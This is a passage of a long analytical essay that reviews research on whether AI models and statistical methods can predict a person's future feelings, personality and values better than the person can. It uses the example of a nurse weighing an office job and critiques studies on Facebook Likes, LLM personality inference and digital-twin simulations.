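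None of these participants later developed kidney disease. Walsh and Ayton compared their forecasts with the patients' average, which assumes that participants would have felt the same as the average patient. The studies are good evidence that people discount what others tell them, but they can't show that doing so made any one person's forecast less accurate. A participant who already struggled with hospitals might have been right to expect less than 6.5.

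An assistant with thousands of reports from nurses who moved to office jobs could use them without this habit. The nurse could do the same if somebody showed her the reports and warned her about the habit. Neither is in a good position to predict how she will feel if few people like her have made the move, or if the change alters what she cares about, as can happen with a first child.

### Why experience doesn't correct the errors

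Meyvis and colleagues argue that practice doesn't make people better at predicting their feelings partly because they misremember their predictions. Three days before the 2005 Super Bowl, they asked students to predict their general happiness five days after the game if their team lost. Nineteen fans of the losing team, the Philadelphia Eagles, predicted 3.95 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. They later reported 4.89, and recalled having predicted 4.47. Their predictions were off by 0.94 points on average, but the predictions they remembered were off by only 0.42.

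Among the 73 McCain supporters, the actual forecasting error was 0.84, but the error based on their remembered forecasts was 0.29. Some recalled their forecast before rating their current happiness and still misremembered it, so a wish to match a rating they had just given doesn't explain the result. In further studies of purchases and sweets, people who remembered their forecast more accurately adjusted their next one more, and people reminded of their actual forecast learned more from it.

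People can also misremember their feelings as matching their predictions. People on a bicycle trip enjoyed it less than they had expected, but later remembered enjoying it as much as they had expected. Even an accurate memory may not improve later predictions. In one experiment, people learned that a jellybean tasted just as good whatever flavour they had eaten before it, and remembered this correctly. They still predicted that what came before would affect how much they enjoyed ice cream and songs.

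An assistant that stores the nurse's forecasts next to her later ratings would keep them from being forgotten, but she could do the same with a notebook. An evaluator should therefore decide whether to compare the assistant with the nurse as she normally is or with the nurse when she has a written record of her past forecasts. The second comparison is a harder test for the assistant, and a fairer one if the claim is about what she could know.

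### Forecasts made from a person's record

The most direct comparison between people and a machine used a much simpler method than today's AI. *Affective forecasting as an adaptive learning process* (Takano and Ehring, 2023) compared people's forecasts with those of a Kalman filter, a statistical procedure that updates an estimate with each new measurement. Suppose the filter estimates the nurse's mood at 50 out of 100 and she then reports 70. The filter treats part of the 20-point difference as noise. If it moves 30% of the way, its new estimate is 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 56. The noisier her reports are compared with the real changes in her mood, the less the estimate moves.

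Participants rated their current mood and predicted their later mood. In one study, 62 people predicted two to three hours ahead, and in another, 87 people predicted one to two hours ahead. People's errors were larger than the filter's in both studies. The average gap between a person's error and the filter's was 0.42 standard deviations of that gap across people in the first study and 0.30 in the second. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the filter was more accurate for about 66% of people in the first study and 62% in the second. In a third study, 91 people predicted one minute ahead, and the average gap was 0.17 standard deviations, too small to count as reliable.

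Takano and Ehring found that people tended strongly to project their current mood onto the future, and they suggest that this explains the errors. If the nurse feels 70 now, she may predict about 70 for this evening, while the filter predicts 56. Projecting the current mood works well over one minute, which fits the small difference at that interval. The filter's success is modest, but it uses only past ratings, while the nurse also knows things like who is coming to dinner.

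A filter that tracks mood from hour to hour cannot predict how the nurse would feel in an office where the nurse has never worked. Other recent attempts also predict only a short time ahead. *Can AI help predict how you might be feeling next week?* (Morse, 2026) describes a pilot study by the psychologist Joshua Curtiss in which 34 people with a diagnosed emotional disorder rated how content, cheerful, sad and anxious they were five times a day for two weeks. Curtiss tested about half a dozen kinds of model on each person's data. In preliminary results, the models fitted to each person predicted emotions about a day ahead more accurately than the average response of all participants did.

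The group average is an easy baseline to beat. In Moeck and colleagues' data, differences between people made up more than half of the variation in momentary mood. If the same holds for patients, a model that predicted only each patient's own average would account for more than half of the variation that the group average misses. Morse reports no comparison with the patients' own forecasts. Curtiss doesn't expect to predict how someone will feel on a Tuesday a year from now, since he can't know what news they will get before then, but he thinks predicting a week or two ahead would be useful.

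Language models can use a person's writing in addition to her ratings. Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, tested whether employees' daily reports reveal changes in how happy they were at work. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions* built models from adolescents' own words, some for the whole group and some for each individual. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, found that language models rate emotional material much as people do, which reflects knowledge of how people generally react. None of these teams asked people to make competing forecasts. No published study appears to have compared how accurately a language model and the person herself predict the same later feeling.

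### Where people are hard to beat

| What the person predicts | How well people do | What could improve on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether something familiar will be pleasant or unpleasant | Seldom wrong | Very little |
| How a particular event later today will feel | Small errors, and a fair idea of which events will be worse than usual | Her own past ratings of similar events |
| Her mood in a few hours or tomorrow | Roughly right in level, but too influenced by how she feels now | Her average, adjusted by her forecast |
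| How much bad mood she will have next week | 8 to 16 points out of 100 too high | A record of previous weeks |
| How she will feel some time after a rare event | Often too extreme, with the size of the error in dispute | Reports from people who have been through it |
| A year in a kind of life she hasn't tried | Hardly tested | Reports from similar people, if tastes are similar enough |

The evidence that people predict their feelings about familiar events more accurately comes mainly from studies of ordinary days, which find smaller errors than studies of elections and football games. These studies used different people and questions, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference. The nurse's decision about the office belongs mostly in the last row. If she spends two weeks there first, she can base her forecast on how she felt, and the assistant can learn from her ratings from those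 weeks.

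## Measuring how well models judge personality

Nobody seems to have tested whether a language model can predict people's feelings better than they can themselves, but researchers have compared software with friends and relatives as judges of personality. The popular belief that computers know us better than we know ourselves comes mainly from one of those comparisons.

### Likes against friends

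*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. The questionnaire scored each volunteer on the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). Many volunteers also shared their Facebook Likes, a record of the bands, films, products and pages they had clicked to endorse.

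The model, simple by today's standards, gave every Like a positive, negative or zero weight for each trait and added up the weights of a person's Likes. Suppose the average extraversion score is 3.4 out of 5, a Like for a nightclub counts +0.2 and a Like for a chess site counts −0.3. Someone who liked both would get a predicted score of 3.3. The researchers set the weights using nine tenths of the volunteers and predicted the scores of the remaining tenth, so a volunteer's own answers never helped to predict her score. They repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had predicted everyone's scores.

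The volunteers' Facebook friends rated them on a ten-item version of the questionnaire. The model's scores correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' self-ratings, and the friends' scores at 0.49. If the scores follow bell curves, the model would correctly pick which of two random volunteers had the higher self-rating for extraversion about 69% of the time, and a friend would about 66% of the time.

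The model's accuracy rose with the number of Likes, and it needed about 100 to overtake the average friend in the study. Youyou et al. also compared the model with other kinds of judge, using figures from an earlier meta-analysis, so the spouses and colleagues in this table had not rated the Facebook volunteers.

| Judge | Correlation with the person's self-rating | Likes the model needed to do better |
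|---|---|---|
| Work colleague | 0.27 | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 0.45 | 70 |
| Family member | 0.50 | 150 |
| Spouse | 0.58 | 300 |

The average volunteer had 227 Likes, too few to overtake a spouse.

Stanford University (2015) announced that the computer was more accurate than most friends and family, and that only a spouse came close. According to Cambridge Network's *How to read a digital footprint*, the study produced headlines around the world about computers knowing your personality better than your parents do. The trade publication AIwire (2017), covering a talk by the Cambridge researcher Sandra Matz, wrote that such software knows you better than your spouse does, "maybe better than you know yourself". Neither the figure of 0.56 nor the table supports the suggestion that software may know you better than you know yourself.

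### When the person is the answer key

Suppose the nurse, a friend and a model all rate how conscientious she is, and an evaluator scores the ratings against her questionnaire answers. Her own rating then counts as correct by definition. If she thinks she is careless but is the most careful nurse on the ward, the evaluator will mark a model right for calling her careless and a friend wrong for calling her careful. Even if a model predicted her April answers better than her March answers did, it would only be predicting how she describes herself.

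This kind of scoring can even rank a worse judge above a better one. Suppose people's ratings of their own conscientiousness correlate at 0.7 with how they behave. An observer whose ratings correlate at 0.9 with behaviour, and whose mistakes are unrelated to people's mistakes about themselves, will correlate at only 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 with the self-ratings. Software that copies the self-ratings perfectly will score higher than the observer, because it correlates at 1 with them, even though it correlates at only 0.7 with behaviour.

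The Facebook contest may have leaned this way. The researchers fitted the model to thousands of self-ratings, whereas the friends had never seen any. Likes are also public, so people may use them to show who they think they are. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* compares scores from the same Likes model with the self-ratings of 9,327 people to study how authentically they present themselves online. That study treats a gap between the two scores as information about the person, whereas Youyou and colleagues had to count it as the model's error. Friends sometimes judge better than the person does, as Vazire found for intelligence, so a friend who disagrees with a self-rating may be right.

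### Outcomes beyond the questionnaire

Showing that a model judges a person better than she judges herself requires a measure that doesn't depend on her self-rating. Youyou and colleagues used 13 such measures, including life satisfaction, depression, political attitudes, physical health and substance use. They tested how well trait scores from the model, from friends and from the volunteers themselves predicted each one.

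The model's scores predicted 12 of the 13 outcomes better than the friends' scores did. The friends' scores were better only for life satisfaction, which is the closest of the 13 to a person's good. The model's scores predicted better than the volunteers' own trait scores for four of the 13: substance use, field of study, number of Facebook friends and activity on Facebook. It isn't surprising that Likes were informative about the last two, since the Likes came from Facebook.

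Even the model's advantage in predicting substance use is less impressive than it sounds. The study compared the model with five trait scores from a questionnaire about general tendencies. Nobody asked the volunteers to predict their own smoking, and they would presumably have done well, since they know whether they smoke and most of the outcome data came from their own reports. The model's trait scores may also have picked up information about substance use itself. If people who like a brand of rolling papers tend to rate themselves as open to experience, the model will raise the openness score of anyone who likes that brand. Its openness scores then predict smoking better than the questionnaire's do, though they may be worse measures of openness.

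### Language models that read diaries

A language model can read what people write and say, which ought to reveal more than a list of Likes. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial language models transcripts of people talking, either in a stream of thought or in short daily video diaries. "Zero-shot" means the models weren't trained for the task. Agreement between the models' personality scores and the participants' self-ratings was similar to or better than the usual benchmarks, and the average score across models agreed best.

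This study did not test the models against the judgements of participants' friends or family. It compared its result with figures from earlier research, and the paper's abstract lists agreement between people and those who know them as one of several "established benchmarks". The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* opens by claiming that AI predicts personality as accurately as "those closest to you", or more so, but says further down that the study did not make that comparison directly.

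The study again used self-ratings as the criterion, and it tied the models to them even more closely than the Facebook study did, because the researchers asked each model to answer the personality questions as the participant would. An answer that corrected for an error in the participant's self-image would have gone against the instructions.

A follow-up, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on short diaries from 108 people. Participants spent about a minute a day describing the day's most significant event. They recorded 15 diaries on average, of about 120 words each, so the models had some 1,800 words per person. The models rated tendencies linked to mental disorder, such as negative mood and disinhibition, rather than ordinary traits. Across people, their ratings correlated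 at 0.42 on average with the participants' own, slightly below the published figures of 0.43 to 0.45 for people who know the participant. For telling one person's worse days from their better ones, the correlation was 0.28.

Trainee clinicians had also interviewed every participant in this study, which provided a criterion beyond the questionnaire. Each of the models' ratings was related to what the interviewers found. Interviewers still depend a good deal on what participants tell them, but they can press for details and form their own views. The models' ratings and the participants' own were also related in similar ways to other measures, such as attachment style and stress, except for antagonism and rigid perfectionism. These results are a good reason to use diaries where a long questionnaire would be a burden, but they don't show that the models detected anything the participants had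 missed. According to the University of Michigan, it is still unknown whether AI could predict relationships, health or careers better than self-ratings do.

### What ordinary text reveals

The nurse's assistant has her messages and requests, not diaries recorded for researchers, and the kind of text makes a large difference to how well a model can judge personality. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared chatbots instructed to probe for the user's traits, chat like an acquaintance, or help as an assistant would. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Facebook status updates and found smaller errors for women and younger people on several traits. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) used transcripts of research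 interviews to test models with and without special training.

| What the model had to go on | Typical correlation with self-ratings | Share of the variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a chatbot acting as an assistant | 0.13 | 2% |
| Conversation with a chatbot acting as an acquaintance | 0.25 | 6% |
| Conversation with a chatbot that probes for traits | 0.44 | 19% |
| Facebook status updates | 0.29 | 8% |
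| Research interviews | Below 0.26 | Under 7% |
| Facebook Likes | 0.56 | 31% |

The interview result is hard to reconcile with Wright and colleagues'. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, also tested models on 555 interviews in which people described recent emotional and social experiences, and stressed the models' limitations. They compared the models' ratings with a ten-item questionnaire that had only two questions per trait, so the questionnaire may explain part of the shortfall. A measure's reliability is its consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, and two measures cannot normally correlate by more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a short questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6 and a model's ratings have a reliability of 0.7 (the figure in Ringwald and colleagues' study), the highest possible correlation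 is √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.65, which is still well above 0.26.

Training models for the task may matter too. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models without this training performed worst at scoring open-ended answers, and that customised models agreed better with self-ratings. Wright and colleagues, however, found that models without special training matched or outperformed specially built ones. These studies used different models, texts and questionnaires, so any single correlation is a poor measure of how accurately AI in general judges personality.

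*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), from ETH Zurich, is the study closest to the nurse's situation. The researchers collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, an average of 93 each. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, to sort users into three groups on each trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported an accuracy of up to 60%, compared with the one in three expected from random guessing.

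Interia's *AI poprawnie odgaduje osobowość na podstawie czatów. Może tobą manipulować*, a Polish press report, gives the full range of accuracy as 35.0% to 61.8% and calls this high precision without mentioning chance. The lowest figure is less than two percentage points above chance, and the highest is not quite twice chance. According to the same report, the model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability and worst on conscientiousness, and it improved with longer chat histories. Cögendez and colleagues say only that the models beat chance "in multiple cases". Their best-known figure is a 44% improvement over the baseline for extraversion, in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline is one in three, that means an accuracy of 48%.

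Even one in three may be too low a baseline. If 55% of users belonged to the middle group on some trait, a program that always answered "medium" would be right 55% of the time. An evaluator should therefore check how large the groups were before judging an accuracy figure. The ETH team was studying privacy, where any reliable gain over chance is worrying because a company could use it on millions of people. Showing that the assistant knows the nurse better than she does would take much more than a gain over chance.

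Larger models may well improve on all these numbers. A better score against self-ratings would mean that a model had become better at predicting what people say about themselves.

### Same scores, opposite interests

Even if a model measured the nurse's traits perfectly, a colleague with the same five scores could have different interests. The nurse lives alone, and the ward team is most of her social life. The colleague might have a small daughter who wakes at night and a husband who also works shifts. On almost any standard of good, it could then be better for the nurse to stay and for the colleague to leave.

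A program that recommended jobs from trait scores alone would have to give both women the same advice, so it would be wrong about one of them. If 100 nurses share the same scores and the office is better for 60 of them, no rule based on those scores alone can be right about more than 60. Measuring traits more accurately can't raise that limit, because the differences that matter are in people's friends, debts, children and commitments. The ETH team's three groups for each of five traits allow only 3⁵ = 243 profiles, so in a country of 50 million adults, about 200,000 people would share each profile on average.

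A trait score alone also can't show which choice is better for someone. The nurse's conscientiousness might make her happy in an office job, where she can finish what she starts, or miserable there because she has broken her promise to see two trainees qualify. Her score is much the same whichever job she takes, so using it to choose between them requires a further claim about how conscientious people fare in each. That claim would have to come from data about other people, and it could still be false of her.

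Some interests do follow fairly closely from traits. If the nurse is much more prone to anxiety than most people, a job with frequent emergencies probably causes her more distress than it causes her colleagues, and a hedonist would count that against the ward. But she may be proud of the work and think it is worth the anxiety. On an informed-desire theory, the question is whether she would still think so if she knew everything relevant, and a neuroticism score doesn't help answer it.

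## Checking whether a model knows the individual or only the type

The nurse's assistant has far more information than five trait scores, but a prediction made from two years of her messages may still be no more than a description of people like her. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that she ranks regular hours above higher pay. If 80 in every 100 nurses of her age rank them that way, the assistant could have made the same prediction without reading her messages. To find out whether the assistant has learnt anything about this particular nurse, an evaluator has to compare its accuracy with that of the best type-level prediction, which uses only what is true of people like her.

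### A thousand simulated people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built a simulation of each of 1,052 US adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered the person's life story, family, health, money and politics. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, played games for money and filled in a personality questionnaire. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

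The researchers gave a language model what a participant had told them and had it answer the survey as that person. When they also gave it the participant's other survey answers, they left out the ones it had to predict. They dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated interview questions, leaving 150. In the current version of the paper, which appeared in 2026 under a new title, the model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

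Always picking the most common answer to each question, with no information about the participant, would match the participant's answer 59.3% of the time. The model matched it 60.4% of the time when given little more than the participant's age, gender, race and politics, and 72.8% when given the interview and the surveys together. When asked again two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

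Park and colleagues report normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest agreement. For the best simulation it is 72.8 / 79.5 = 92%, which sounds as if the model had captured nearly everything about the person that stays the same. But the commonest answer already reaches 59.3 / 79.5 = 75% on this scale. A better measure is how much of the distance between the commonest answer and the person's own consistency the model covers:

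(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 67%

| Prediction made from | Correct answers | Divided by test-retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

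(Park and colleagues calculate the ratio for each person before averaging, which makes some of their figures a point higher.)

The much-quoted figure of 85% comes from the earlier version of the paper, which used GPT-4o with interviews alone. The model matched 68.85% of participants' answers, participants matched 81.25% of their own, and 68.85 / 81.25 is 0.85. That version still counted the 27 questions that nearly repeated the interview. On the remaining 150, the ratio for GPT-4o is 83%.

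Even 67% is somewhat generous, because a model that knew people's settled answers could predict their responses more accurately than their own earlier answers do, as in the example of the nurse's slips. Test-retest agreement of 79.5% implies that people give their settled answers about 89% of the time (the square root of 0.795). Measured against 89%, the simulation would have closed only 13.5 / 29.7 = 45% of the gap.

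### Whom the simulation resembles

Those 13.5 points are still evidence that the model had learnt something about individuals. Park and colleagues tested this more directly by running a generic simulation with no information about anybody. For 200 participants, the simulation that had only demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. With the interview and surveys, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. In a harder test, the simulation with the interview and surveys agreed with the person only 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographic simulation.

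The researchers also had Claude read the same 200 people's transcripts and mark whether each one stated or implied the answer to each survey question. Claude found stated answers to 10.5% of the questions, and stated or implied answers to 41.4%. It found stated or implied answers to about 70% of questions about facts, behaviour and self-description, but only about a quarter of those about political and moral attitudes.

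Inferences from a transcript differ in how personal they are. One participant had been "on disability for about 17 years", so a model can safely infer that they have no supervisor at work. Another described being very liberal in almost all situations, and Claude inferred their view of the death penalty from that. In the second case, Claude used the person's words only to place them in a group and then gave the group's usual answer, which would be wrong for any liberal who supports the death penalty.

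When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each two-hour interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 20%, about 24 minutes, gave most of the benefit of the full interview.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, and revised the paper afterwards.

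### Choices with money at stake

In the games, participants could earn up to $10 depending on their choices. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction missed. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, the simulation with demographics by 0.27, and the one with interviews and surveys by 0.29. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so predictions could have been more accurate, but the richer data didn't improve them.

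The simulations favored the most profitable choice more than real people did. None of the speakers said in their transcripts how they would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. If that is true of the nurse, two years of complaints about her pay could be a poor guide to which salary would make her move.

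The smallest errors on the games, 0.24 and 0.25, came from models trained on participants' answers. Those models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. A model can therefore have the smallest error in predicting individuals while barely distinguishing between them.

### The Columbia twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much less benefit from rich data. A digital twin here is a language model that predicts a particular person's answers from a file about that person. The Columbia University team studied people who had already taken well over two hours to answer more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. These people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

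This study measures accuracy by how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and its accuracy is 0.833. A twin that answers at random therefore scores quite well.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
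| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Going from demographics to 500 answers brought the twin closer to the person by about a hundredth of a point on a seven-point scale (0.002 × 6), a difference that could easily be chance. The twin still missed by about a point and a half. The correlation improved more, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. If the predictions and answers followed bell curves, the twin would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time.

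A good correlation can coexist with large errors, as it did in the nurse's forecasts of how rested she would feel. Peng and colleagues conclude that the fuller twins are somewhat better at ranking people than at predicting any one person's answer.

Peng and colleagues also found that the full twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information (0.175 of the scale apart) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Part of that difference would exist even for a good twin, because people make slips in their answers that the model wouldn't reproduce. But the twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

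The files may be part of the problem. The team trained a separate conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the full files and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. So either the 500 questions missed much of what decides these answers, or the answers are hard to predict from any file.

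### Across people and across questions

Park and colleagues report correlations above 0.8 for personality, while the Columbia figure is 0.20. Much of the difference arises because the two teams correlated different things.

Suppose nurses rate how much they enjoy patients, paperwork, tea breaks and meetings from 1 to 7, and the average ratings are 6, 2, 5 and 3. One nurse answers 7, 1, 4 and 4. If a program predicts the average ratings for every nurse, its predictions will correlate at 0.89 with her answers *across questions*, because she too prefers patients to paperwork. It will do about as well for most of her colleagues. But when we correlate *across people* on one question, such as meetings, the program predicts 3 for everybody. Its predictions don't distinguish nurses who like meetings more from those who like them less, so its correlation counts as 0.

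For each participant, Park and colleagues correlated the model's scores on five traits with the participant's own. With demographics alone, the correlation was 0.73, but the errors were as large as if the model had given everyone the average score on each trait. People tend to rate themselves higher on the same traits, so a model can get that pattern right without knowing the individual. With the interview and surveys, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell from 0.65 to 0.47 on a five-point scale. The fall in error is the better sign that the model had learnt about individuals.

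Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, measured both kinds of correlation on the same twins, some of them built from the Columbia group's public files. Across 17 reasoning and decision tasks, correlations across questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and no better than chance for about half the tasks.

Language models are good at estimating how people will answer on average, which requires no personal data. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026), Rotem Monsa and colleagues had GPT-4 write personality questions based on a psychiatric manual and an astrology textbook, then estimate each question's average answer before anybody had replied. Its estimates correlated with the averages of 600 people at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for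 the astrological ones. The researchers warn that predicting averages doesn't show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals. The same warning applies to any model that scores well across questions.

An evaluator can separate the two skills by subtracting the average answer to each question before calculating correlations. The nurse in the example differs from her colleagues' average by +1, −1, −1 and +1. The program that returns averages predicts a difference of 0 every time, so it no longer gets its 0.89 correlation.

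### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of correlation doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Rich data made the simulation resemble the actual person instead of a generic one in Park and colleagues' study, but not in the Columbia study.

The most likely reason is that the personal data was more closely related to the questions in some studies than in others. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey and from an interview about the person's life, so someone's view on one moral question could help predict their view on another. The Columbia team had to predict reactions to unfamiliar articles, job adverts and pricing from personality and reasoning tests. Zhang and Ma's results fit this explanation. When they predicted personality answers, a twin given only the information most relevant to personality did nearly as well as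 one given everything.

Peng and colleagues had also pointed out that nobody outside Park's team could check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey, because the data weren't public. The current version of Park and colleagues' paper partly addresses this problem by dropping the 27 questions and counting how many answers the transcripts reveal, but the interviews remain private.

In Park and colleagues' comparison, a newer model made better predictions overall but hardly any more use of personal data. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of the richest simulation from 68.3% to 72.8%, and that of the demographic simulation from 56.2% to 60.4%. The advantage from personal data was therefore almost unchanged, at 12.1 points with the old model and 12.4 with the new one. The main Columbia results come from GPT-4.1, but the team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro,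 and its best correlation with any setup was 0.23.

### Attraction between two particular people

Some of what matters to a person isn't a feature of that person. Sunstein's example of local knowledge was romantic attraction, and *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested how well a machine could predict it. In two speed-dating studies, single people completed more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences. They then met each other on dates, which lasted four minutes according to Discover's *Can a computer predict romantic chemistry*.

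The researchers split each person's desire for each partner into parts. Suppose the average rating is 5 out of 10, Anna rates everybody about 1 point higher than other people do, and everybody rates Ben about half a point higher than they rate other men. We would then expect Anna to give Ben 6.5. If she gives him 8, the remaining 1.5 is particular to Anna and Ben. Joel and colleagues' programs could partly predict how much a person would desire others in general and how much others would desire that person, but they couldn't predict the part particular to the pair. According to Joel, quoted by ScienceBlog, that part may be impossible to predict because the meeting itself creates something the two people share.

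The programs were simpler than current language models, and a four-minute date gives little time for an attraction to form. But later work suggests that the missing information appears only after people meet. *A Critical Review of the Literature* describes a study by Eastwick and colleagues in which 208 single people reported on 1,065 potential partners over seven months. Few of the participants' own characteristics predicted their interest, and their views of the particular partner predicted it better. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* found that people's impressions right after a speed date, including how compatible they felt with that particular partner, were among the best predictors of what happened later.

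A job may work the same way. The assistant can know that the nurse usually gets on with colleagues and that the office is friendly. But whether she will get on with the woman at the next desk depends on both of them, and neither the nurse nor the assistant has evidence of that before the two women meet. After a week in the office, the nurse has some evidence, but the assistant has none unless the nurse writes about it.

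### Where unusual values get lost

Type-level prediction fails most often for people whose values are unusual. If 80 of 100 similar nurses would rather have regular hours and 20 would rather keep working nights, a program that predicts regular hours for everyone is 80% accurate. That figure doesn't show that the program is wrong about all 20 who prefer nights.

The same thing happens on a scale. If a well-calibrated model's predictions account for a given share of the variation between people, it will, on average, place a person only that share of the way from the group average to her true rating. Suppose nurses rate the importance of sitting with dying patients at 4 out of 7 on average, and our nurse rates it 7. At the Columbia correlation of 0.20, the share is 0.20², or 4%, so the model will place people like her at about 4 + 0.04 × 3 = 4.12. Even at a correlation of 0.9, it will place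 them at about 6.4. Colleagues whose true rating is 4 will still be placed at about 4 on average.

The twins behave much as this predicts. Zhang and Ma found that the further a person's answer was from the average, the more the twin erred in the direction of the average. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a person who answers 7 may have answered higher than usual that day. Peng and colleagues' twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

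A language model's picture of a type of person may not match the population either. In a vaccine scenario that Zhang and Ma used, roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the twins run on five of their models refused only 0.2% to 9.4% of the time. A model can therefore misjudge an unusual person because she differs from people like her or because its picture of those people is wrong.

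### Whether more personal data helps

Personal data can correct a prediction based on a person's type, but the rarer the preference, the more evidence it takes. Suppose 60% of nurses who prefer nights have turned down a day post, compared with 10% of other nurses. If 20 nurses in 100 prefer nights, 12 of them and 8 of the others will have turned one down. A nurse who has refused a day post is then 60% likely to prefer nights, and a good assistant should change its prediction. If only 1 nurse in 100 prefers nights, the same refusal raises the probability to only about 6%. An assistant that kept predicting the ordinary preference would be reasoning correctly, but it would be wrong about every nurse who has the rare one.

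In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the spread among real people once the model had the interview and surveys. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups shrank from 7.9 points to 5.2, about the same as the gap between groups in how consistently people repeat their own answers. This is encouraging for people with strong political views, but many people are "very conservative", so better predictions for them may only reflect better knowledge of the type. It is less clear that the data would help someone with an unusual combination of views, and the Columbia results suggest that a large file on other subjects adds little.

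Evidence about the value itself helps most, and the easiest way to get it is to ask. Suppose 1 in 100 nurses has the value, nearly all of them would report it, and only 1 in 1,000 of the others would report it by mistake. Among 1,000 nurses there would be about 10 true reports and 1 false one, so a nurse who reports the value is 91% likely to have it. But the assistant would then know about the value only because she reported it. It would know her better than she knows herself only if her behaviour revealed a value that she misreports, and some of the experience that formed her values probably left no record.

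*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) suggests more generally that the easily copied parts of a person are those she shares with her type, while the parts that are hard to copy come from her own history. This is a philosophical reading that Brunet hasn't tested, but an evaluator could test part of it on the nurse.

The evaluator would ask her the same questions in March and April, and pick out those where her March answer differs from the most common one. For the average participant in Park and colleagues' study, that would be about 61 of 150 survey questions. The evaluator would then score the assistant on her April answers to those questions only. Some of the 61 March answers would be slips, so scoring against them would mark a model wrong for giving her settled answer. A program that always gives the most common answer would score close to zero on this set, apart from the questions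 where her March answer was a slip, so anything the assistant scores above that comes from knowing how she differs from other people.

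## Separating what people will choose from what is good for them

An assistant could correctly predict every answer on which the nurse differs from her colleagues and still not know what is good for her. This can easily happen if the assistant has learnt to predict her behaviour, because people often do things that aren't in their interests. Suppose she gets home from a night shift, means to watch one or two short videos in bed, and watches thirty. The app may have predicted that she would watch all thirty, but that doesn't show whether they were good for her.

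Recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products each person sees, are a good place to study the gap between what people will choose and what is good for them. Companies train them on records of what people do and test them on millions of users at a time.

### What a recommender is accurate about

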